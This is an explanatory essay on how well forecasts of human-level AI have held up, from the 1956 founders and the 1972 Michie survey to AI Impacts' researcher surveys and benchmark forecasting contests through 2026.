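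Surveys of the general public also find a gap between laypeople and experts, but in these the laypeople expect AI sooner. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2019 report on American opinion, compares the public's forecasts with those of AI researchers. GovAI thought the difference was too large to be explained by the two surveys' different definitions.

This doesn't show that experts are good at predicting human-level AI. The median predicted dates for AGI researchers and other AI researchers are both still in the future, so nobody can yet say which group is more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to distrust expert judgement on this question, and those don't depend on the spreadsheet. But the claim that their data show experts do no better than amateurs rests on an error. Muehlhauser had quoted a complaint about "experts and novices" on his page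 about AI timelines, and he cut the phrase two months after Grace's correction.

The error doesn't affect the spread of the dates or the test of the Maes-Garreau law. The twenty-year cluster also remains, in its weaker form. The failed predictions still resemble the rest, but this finding is based on only 15 cases and concerns only how far ahead people looked. The failure of a twenty-year prediction made in 1965 doesn't by itself show that one made in 2015 is wrong.

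### Who gets into a collection

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in AI Impacts' version by where they came from, and found that about 70% belonged to just three groups:

- Five were by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971.
- Eighteen were by a close circle of futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists such as Extropy Chat.
- Twenty-three were by people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

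(Muehlhauser lists another 29 as "other", but that would make 75. He probably meant 19.)

The collection also reflects who was searching. MIRI created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was very active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine-learning community might have found a fairly different set of predictions, and he came across several suitable ones that weren't in the collection. So the twenty-year cluster may partly reflect the habits of one social circle. The table fits this suspicion, since it shows that futurists and AGI researchers are much more likely than other AI researchers to predict AI in 10 to 25 years.

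A second problem is that people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date. To see how much this matters, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three surveys gave later dates than the statements, by 23, 11 and 7 years. One gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts puts the typical difference at about a decade, but the comparison is very rough. For example, it includes Kruel's interviews both as a survey and as statements.

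Surveys can't correct for who enters the field, and someone who thinks general AI is hopeless is unlikely to spend a career on it. AI Impacts estimates in *AI Timelines* that this makes experts' dates too early by decades, and that the effect is stronger for AGI researchers. The direction is plausible, but the size is hard to establish. AGI researchers give dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers do, but that might be because they are optimists or because they have thought more about the problem, and the gap alone can't show which.

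Public predictions about AI are still bolder than survey forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Someone who knew only the public statements of 2025 would misjudge what most experts expected, and people who judge the 1960s by its famous quotations may be making the same mistake.

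### The survey of 1972

The earliest known survey on human-level AI is from 1972, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question before 2005. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the results. Donald Michie worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, and the 67 people in the poll were British and American computer scientists working in the field or close to it. One question was how many years it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie published the answers as a graph. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, printed a table of what appear to be the same answers, and Muehlhauser takes these figures from it:

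| Expected wait | Share of answers | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | None |

The answers may not have been ranges. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 answers and thinks people chose from about five options, one of which was 50 years. Someone who expected to wait 35 years might have rounded up to 50. The median answer is 50 years on her reading and somewhere between 20 and 50 on Muehlhauser's. AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, writes that almost all respondents expected to wait more than 20 years. That can't be right if 27% expected to wait 20 years or less, though it could be roughly right if those people meant "about 20".

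On any of these readings, most respondents were much more cautious than Simon, who had allowed twenty years in 1960, and more cautious than the researchers Darrach had described in *Life* two years before the survey. Grace points out that the median answer was further off than in almost all later surveys up to 2015, where it was typically thirty to forty years away.

The survey also includes many more people than the early part of the collection. MIRI's original data contained only 11 other predictions from before 1980, so the poll's respondents outnumber them by nearly six to one. Yet the whole poll was given the same weight as one person's guess. (It seems to have been entered twice by accident, once from each of the 1973 papers.) Grace argues that if the poll and the individual predictions disagree, the individual predictions are the outliers.

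That is a good argument about 1972 but a weaker one about earlier years. By 1972 researchers had spent 16 years since the Dartmouth workshop finding out how hard the problem was. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation. He also thought it was much easier to send a machine to the Moon and back than to the tobacconist, because on the way to the shop the stairs might be blocked or the door locked. People who had learned such lessons would give later dates than they might have in 1957.

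No survey shows what the whole field expected in 1957, but the public predictions look optimistic. AI Impacts found that the six earliest predictions in its version of the collection all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole collection. If each prediction had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (½⁶). But the predictors had chosen to speak publicly, and several of the founders knew one another, so their predictions weren't independent.

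When Grace wrote about the 1972 poll in January 2015, almost three quarters of the respondents hadn't yet been proven wrong. The fifty-year period ended in 2022. If the middle group meant "by 2022", then 59% of the answers have now turned out too early, and only the most cautious 42% are still open. So it is fair to say that most of the field in 1972 was too optimistic, but false that the whole field was wildly optimistic.

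AI Impacts couldn't tell whether Michie ran the poll himself, and his article doesn't explain how the 67 respondents were chosen. Researchers had political reasons to be careful about what they said. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of a meeting on the dangers of machine intelligence that Michie attended in June 1972, argues that the participants called it "too early" to discuss the effects on society partly because their funding was under threat. It is hard to say whether such worries would make predicted dates earlier or later, because a machine due soon might frighten the public and one due in sixty years might not seem worth funding.

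Michie made modest claims for the results. He wrote that no objective basis yet existed for predicting the rate of progress, so people could only collect samples of opinion.

The most serious gap in the 1972 survey is that respondents don't seem to have been asked how confident they were. Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom asked the most-cited AI scientists for dates at 10%, 50% and 90% confidence, and the median answers were about 12, 38 and 58 years away. These fall into three different rows of the 1972 table. So the 1972 respondents could, in principle, all have held the same view and split three ways because they understood the question differently.

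The respondents to the 1972 poll probably did disagree, since experts today do. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The 1972 poll didn't measure respondents' own uncertainty, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them or tell whether they were overconfident.

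## Why did the optimistic dates fail?

### Early success on the easy problems

Two years before Simon's ten-year predictions fell due, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI projects kept going wrong in the same way. In game playing, problem solving and translation, researchers got impressive results quickly, expected much more to follow, and then got stuck. (Pattern recognition, the fourth field he looked at, had been hard from the start.)

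Translation was his clearest case. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, which swapped words in one language for words in another. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation, but by 1963 Oettinger called the outlook for high-quality translation "grim". Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had reviewed the field, explained that so many of his colleagues had thought a working system was close because they had solved a large number of problems in the first year. They hadn't realised that these were the simplest problems and that the "few" remaining were very hard.

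A predicted date can be far too early when the hardest problems are left for last. Suppose a task consists of 100 problems, and a team solves 80 in the first year. At that pace, it would finish in another three months. But if each of the remaining 20 takes a hundred times as long as an early one, the team needs 25 more years.

Herbert Gelernter, who wrote a program that proved theorems in school geometry, made this mistake in 1960. He wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. In 1965 Dreyfus called that prediction "totally discredited".

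Dreyfus doubted that the early successes were progress toward human-level AI. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon.

The trouble with this explanation is that projects that succeed also start with easy problems. The Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 lasted 12 seconds, and less than 16 years later two men flew across the Atlantic without stopping. Anyone who had compared the Wrights to tree-climbers would have been wrong, but couldn't have known it from the length of the first flight.

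### Chess and the one-year-old

Early researchers also misjudged which problems were easy. They tended to rank tasks by how hard people find them, so chess seemed to require great intelligence and recognising a face seemed trivial. According to a later history that Muehlhauser quotes, nobody paid attention to the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes what is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have spent about a billion years getting good at seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing the effort. Deliberate reasoning evolved recently, and people notice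 it because they are bad at it.

In the 1950s, it was reasonable to assume, mistakenly, that tasks easy for people would be easy for computers. Armstrong and colleagues point out that computers were already doing complicated calculations that only highly skilled people had been able to do. Nobody had a good reason to suspect that parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, would be much harder. Simon held on to a version of this view, saying that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time it takes to recognise your mother.

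But a forecaster could know about the problem and still give a bad date. I. J. Good came very close to Moravec's paradox in 1962, when he said that matching a small lizard would be the hard part, yet he predicted human-level AI for 1978.

The paradox is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Dreyfus considered translation the field's most unequivocal failure, but by 2021 Mitchell was listing it, along with chess and Go, among the things that had turned out relatively easy for machines. Mitchell listed conversation among the hardest, and within about two years millions of people were talking with chatbots.

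### Plans with missing steps

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar projects have run late. People add up the times for the steps they can picture, so the total leaves out any step they haven't thought of.

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop proposed that ten men work for two months. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Carelessness doesn't explain their optimism, since Armstrong and colleagues found the plan well broken down into parts, and some of the organisers had built working computers or programming languages.

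Predictions about machines that read print went wrong repeatedly. In 1957 a researcher predicted that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Bar-Hillel, who liked to collect failed predictions, quoted this one in 1959. He then passed on the best estimates he knew of for a reliable and versatile reader, which were five years and also proved too early. In 1963 Oettinger still expected that machines in the foreseeable future would read only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages.

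Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which is work that gets done if enough people and money go into it, and "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Managers can often predict quite well how long grind will take, as long as they aren't working on the project themselves. Video games usually come out late, but seldom absurdly late, even though making one takes plenty of creative work. By contrast, mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs. Lenat first scheduled Cyc as if the whole job were grind, and allowed no time for finding out that encyclopedia articles were the wrong thing to encode.

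This explanation fits Cyc better than Simon, who had no schedule for building a machine that could do all human work. It also doesn't explain why the predicted dates were consistently too early, since a missing idea could be found next year as easily as in fifty years. Forecasters who admit that they need an insight should give a wider range of dates, not necessarily a later one.

Insight can also be hard to tell from grind, even afterwards. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks, the basis of today's machine-learning systems, had existed since the 1970s. They became useful around 2010 because of huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. The first two are mostly grind. Moravec had blamed slow computers for the founders' failures, and on this evidence he was at least partly right. Someone who said in 1970 that AI needed a new idea would also have been partly right,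 but might have spent forty years looking for it when AI needed faster chips more urgently.

### Forecasts without feedback

According to the psychological research that Armstrong and Sotala rely on, the quality of experts' judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a task repeats, can be broken into parts and soon shows them whether they were right. They do badly on one-off problems with late feedback or none. Only one of the ten conditions on the researchers' list, that everyone expects some errors, clearly favours people who predict human-level AI.

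Feedback matters most, and long forecasts provide very little of it. A researcher who makes a twenty-year forecast at 30 learns the result at 50, and may have retired before a second one, made then, comes due. The Dartmouth organisers had plenty of feedback about what they could get a computer to do, but that didn't teach them how long it would take to reproduce a mind.

This doesn't fully explain why the dates were too early, though. A forecaster who never learns the results could just as easily get into the habit of saying 200 years. A lack of feedback would make forecasts poor, and the wide scatter of dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection fits that well, but something else must explain the founders' optimism.

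Researchers also didn't always use the feedback they had. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a chess program and said that reaching their goals would need "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960 the program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus complains that they kept silent about its difficulties, and that Simon's next article on chess, in 1962, announced a program for "highly creative" endgames. Dreyfus was a hostile critic, but even he praised Newell for admitting in December 1962 that most of the problems in organising such programs were still unsolved to some extent. Newell admitted this in a technical memo that few people outside the field would have seen.

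### Money and headlines

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, blamed the pressure to win funding. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". His account is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion because he was describing his own field and had nothing to gain by saying it.

Sponsors and newspapers exaggerated too. In 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, an early neural network built by Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Companies have similar reasons to promise early dates. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars on the road in a year, but the company missed that target.

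Predictions that are too early can also cost a field its funding. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reported that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then cancelled all its funding for translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a very negative review of AI for the British government, which led it to end support for AI research at all but two universities. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, after another round of disappointment, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

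These losses don't remove the incentive to give early dates, because the person who gives one gets the attention, while the whole field loses funding, including researchers who never gave a date.

A stronger objection is that a researcher who cared only about his reputation would have chosen a date just after his retirement, rather than one ten years away. Simon also seems to have believed his predictions, since he defended them in a private email forty years later, when he no longer needed a grant. Incentives probably had more effect on which forecasts the public heard than on what the founders believed.

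### How the critics' forecasts have held up

ALPAC made the most defensible forecast of the three well-known critics. It named one task and claimed only that success wasn't close, and good translation of general scientific text took decades more to achieve. Lighthill's pessimism is harder to judge. He was right if he meant that general intelligence wasn't near, but wrong if he meant that AI wouldn't produce useful programs soon, because expert systems were earning money within about ten years.

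Dreyfus took a bigger risk than either, because he tried to say which tasks computers would never do in their current form. He thought people relied on three abilities that programs lacked:

- People take in information at the edge of their attention. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, and only then starts "counting out" possible moves one by one.
- They can tell which features of a problem matter before they try to solve it.
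- They tolerate ambiguity. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, so a program that has to fix every meaning exactly can't fix any of them first.

Betting on horses shows the difficulty. A program could do well using the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the deciding fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Nobody can list every such fact in advance, and a program that had to check each one would never finish.

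From this argument Dreyfus worked out what digital computers could and couldn't do:

| Kind of task | His examples | His verdict in 1965 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Possible | Machines do it |
| Simple formal problems | Checkers, reading a typed page | Possible | Machines do it |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go | Possible to a small extent | Machines beat the best players, from 1997 at chess and 2016 at Go |
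| Everyday, informal tasks | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising distorted patterns | Impossible | Machines do all three, often well |

Hubert Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day. Hand-written rules did get stuck on ordinary language and messy images, for roughly the reasons he gave, and anyone who had followed his advice in 1965 would have avoided much wasted effort. But his long-range claims have failed. He wrote that "the boundary is near", and that researchers could do nothing directly towards building intelligent machines until they had an entirely different kind of computer.

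Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus on this point, saying that he was sloppy with words and that by "digital computer" he meant one running the hand-written, symbolic programs of the time. That is a fair reading of much of the paper, but it doesn't fit the ending, where Dreyfus looks forward to "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues also read him as saying that progress had a limit, and they count this as overconfidence.

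Go is an especially awkward case for Dreyfus. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and then searched through what might follow. This is close to how Dreyfus said people play chess, so he was right about what was missing but wrong to conclude that digital computers couldn't have it.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, had made much the same objection at the time. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm existed because he could not imagine one. He also found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess. By 1967 an MIT chess program had beaten Dreyfus.

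By 1965 there was already an alternative to hand-written rules, because Rosenblatt had demonstrated his perceptron. Hubert Dreyfus later wrote an essay with his brother Stuart that describes two rival schools, one using logic to solve problems and the other simulating neurons that learn. If Hubert had said in 1965 that the first school would fail and the second might not, he would have made one of the best forecasts in the history of the field.

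### Mitchell's four fallacies

In 2021 Mitchell argued that researchers were still making the old mistakes. She described four:

1. They treat success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, as in Dreyfus's story of the tree. Dreyfus later called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel.
2. They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines.
3. They describe programs with words such as "read", "learn" and "understand", and then believe the words. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott had suggested that anyone tempted to call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should call it "G0034" instead, and see if it still seemed to understand anything.
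4. They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine can have it without a body.

Mitchell's third point has aged best. By 2021, programs had beaten human scores on tests with names like "reading comprehension", but she warned that they were still far from reading as well as people do. She was right about those programs, and a test's name is still a poor guide to what it measures.

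Mitchell's main example of the first fallacy that now looks doubtful is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that admirers had called a step toward general intelligence. Larger models of the same kind, with further training, became chatbots that can write programs, discuss legal problems and explain jokes. These may still fall short of human-level AI, but GPT-3 does look like a step toward something much more general. Deep Blue, which Mitchell also mentions, did not lead to more general systems. It is a mistake to assume that every narrow success is a first step toward general intelligence, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict which successes will be.

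The fourth looks weaker too. Mitchell wrote "No body needed!" to mock the idea that matching the brain's computing power might be enough, yet chatbots have learned a great deal about the physical world from text alone. One could reply that people with bodies wrote the text. Physical skill still lags behind. She opened by saying that self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions had proved harder than expected. Conversational companions became common within about two years, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but nobody can yet rely on a robot to run a household.

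Mitchell was more careful than Dreyfus. She gave no date, and called it an open question whether adding data and network layers would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. That makes her hard to refute, but she also gets little credit for a forecast. The closest she came to one was saying that the cycle of AI booms and winters was "likely to continue". No winter has come in the five years since, though one still could.

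### Would the critics have persuaded anyone?

After reading Dreyfus's paper, Muehlhauser thought its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, and he guessed that they would have persuaded him at the time. He had expected to dislike the paper because some of the histories he had read called it badly informed, and he doubted that a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger would have much to say about computers.

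He wasn't confident of this, and gave good reasons. In 1965 he might not have understood the argument, might have decided it contained some technical mistake because the experts weren't impressed, or might never have opened the paper. Armstrong and colleagues think readers in 1965 would have been justified in finding Dreyfus somewhat implausible, since he was an outsider contradicting people who knew far more about computers.

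Some of AI's critics also made poor arguments. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI that relied on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal logic. Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters, partly because Taube never explained why the theorem should stop a machine but not a human brain. A reader convinced by Taube would have been right to doubt the founders' dates, but for a poor reason.

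Even the sceptics among the insiders are hard to pick out. Muehlhauser counts Shannon as one because he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. But Mitchell lists him with the optimists, and in 1961 Shannon said he confidently expected that within 10 or 15 years a laboratory would produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame".

Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that he could not read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years had turned out. Chatbots were then still poor at the ambiguous, everyday language that Dreyfus had said digital computers could not handle. Someone reading Dreyfus's paper for the first time in 2026 would probably be less impressed.

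## Have forecasters since 2016 expected too little?

Forecasters have usually expected too little progress on tests of language, mathematics and exam knowledge, and around 2022 some missed by a huge margin. They have more often expected too much of robots, game-playing programs and computer hardware. They may be improving, since a large group that predicted benchmark scores for 2025 came close on most. The evidence is firmer than anything from the founders' time because forecasters gave dates or probabilities for many specific events, and people later checked the outcomes.

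### How far the researchers' date has moved

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, almost all the questions stayed the same in the first three surveys, so new wording can't explain why those answers changed. The table shows the year by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance, using figures from Portfolio, Asterisk and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

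| Survey | Researchers | Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In eight years the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop are simply time passing, and the rest is because the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. Most of that shift came between summer 2022 and October 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

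None of these dates has arrived, so the change shows only that later respondents expected faster progress than earlier ones did. The respondents were also mostly different people, as only 45 of the 740 in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a sample with more of them would have given a date before 2042. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

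The gap between the last two columns was even wider in 2016, at 77 years. Respondents answered questions about particular jobs before the one about all occupations, which may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Asterisk compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". People with no settled view make one up when asked, so small differences in wording can have a large effect. Many of the researchers surveyed work on areas such as computer vision or robot arms, and before the survey may never have tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

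Their answers also changed when Grace asked for a probability instead of a year. When asked what year AI would have a 50% chance of succeeding at a certain image-classification task, respondents said 2020. Respondents asked for the chance of success by 2026 also said 50%. If the chance reached 50% in 2020, it should have been well above that six years later.

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts turn survey answers into a single date by fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps take judgement. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are sure human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and 49 are sure it will arrive in 2135. If an analyst averages their probabilities, the chance passes 50% in 2035, but if two of the 51 switch to 2135, it doesn't pass 50% until 2135. Averaging the years instead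 gives 2084 before the switch and 2086 after it.

### Milestones, first good and then bad

Researchers in these surveys also predicted when AI would achieve 32 specific feats, which are easier to check than HLMI. The 2016 group did well, with as many dates too early as too late. By mid-2023, Asterisk had found only one outcome outside the range the researchers had been 90% sure of. They had expected a program to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by then, and none had.

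Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) gave the surveyed researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.19, though another version of the analysis has 0.21. He judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to between 0.26 and 0.29. So the group wasn't clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic.

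It was less accurate about which milestones would come first. If Levermore scored all 32, someone who knew in advance that ten would happen, but not which ones, and gave each milestone a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by the grant-maker Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, language and programming advanced faster than the researchers had expected, games and robotics advanced more slowly, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

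The 2022 group looks much worse, partly because Asterisk checked its predictions in 2023 and the earliest predicted date was 2024. A feat could therefore only count as early, and nine did. Counts of expired predictions have the opposite bias. Three of the nine feats had already happened before the survey, so some respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood the question. One of the three was beating professional poker players, which a program did in 2019.

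The other six are still a serious forecasting error. According to Asterisk, ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. The researchers had given eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. At those odds, about three early arrivals among 32 milestones would be unremarkable, but six is a lot. Five of the six came from one program, though, so they are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones.

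Asterisk suggests that researchers pick a wait that sounds reasonable and keep it as the years pass, as in the complaint that AI is always twenty years away. The figures partly support this, because the median milestone date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right, but in 2022 they expected it in 2025.

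### The benchmark contests

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, so a forecast of a benchmark score is easier to judge than a forecast that AI will write "a good essay". In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict what the best AI score on each of four benchmarks would be each June until 2025. The table covers the first year of their forecasts.

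| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems for strong high school students) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the program) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. They had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would pass 20% on MATH. Steinhardt had expected even less, and he believed most of his colleagues expected less than he did. The forecasters expected too much only on the altered images.

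A one-year benchmark forecast can turn out too low or too high depending on when one company publishes a result. The MATH score came from a single model, Minerva, whose developers happened to publish it on the day the forecasts came due. The previous best was about 7%, so if they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The forecasters would still have been badly wrong about how close such a system was.

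Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, evaluates his own forecasts for the following June. The MATH result came in at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result came in at the 66th. He had therefore expected slightly too much on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, although they made their forecasts a month after Steinhardt and could read his.

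Steinhardt had published his reasons in advance, so he could check those too. He had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that developers would train their next models on more text as well as make them bigger. He admits that two forecasts are very few, but they suggest that an expert who writes down numerical forecasts and studies the errors can improve quickly, which fits the research on feedback.

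The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions that mostly come due within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

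| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these were simple yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, while answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. As with ChatGPT's milestones, the outcomes aren't independent. Language models achieved all four, so anyone who underestimated them in 2022 was bound to do badly on the whole list.

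The superforecasters' habits may have made their forecasts worse. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions but may be a bad one for longer-term ones. He gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until then people who say 0% have a better record than those who correctly say 2%. In their first forecasts for 2024, the superforecasters were 95% sure that no system would score above 55% on MATH. Minerva reached 50% at about the time those forecasts were due, and many of the superforecasters seem not to have known.

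Both groups also expected far too little spending. According to Planned Obsolescence, they thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million, but the most expensive runs had already reached that range by about 2023.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed predictions from 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Some also gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

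| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
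| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so the 86% may refer to the older figure.)

Across the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly what good calibration would give. The forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that AI companies work hard to improve this score, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the scale. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and can't fully explain why the result fell short. In its own tests, all models together had solved only 87% of the problems, so 88% was a high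 score to expect from a single model.

The combined FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly because it mixed forecasts that were too low with others that were too high, which makes its accuracy less impressive. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, as people overreacted to the news.

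The 421 were also unusual. Most had heard about the survey through its organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030, at least twelve years earlier than the median in any of Grace's surveys. If people like this are about right on benchmarks, more typical researchers might well have guessed too low had they been asked. Even this group expected only about half the revenue that the AI companies earned. This was partly because the question used an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion. The group also expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be.

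More typical experts do seem to expect too little. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys LEAP, its panel of computer scientists, economists and people from industry. In results published in February 2026, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites results published after the survey closed, including one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

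This comparison needs care, because a score depends on which problems are in the set. OSWorld's maintainers, for example, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores from before and after come from partly different tests. A company that tests its model on an easier or newer set of problems may appear to beat a forecast about a different set. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues that the institute's blog post overstated a different finding from the same round, about when AI will beat the best human forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer.

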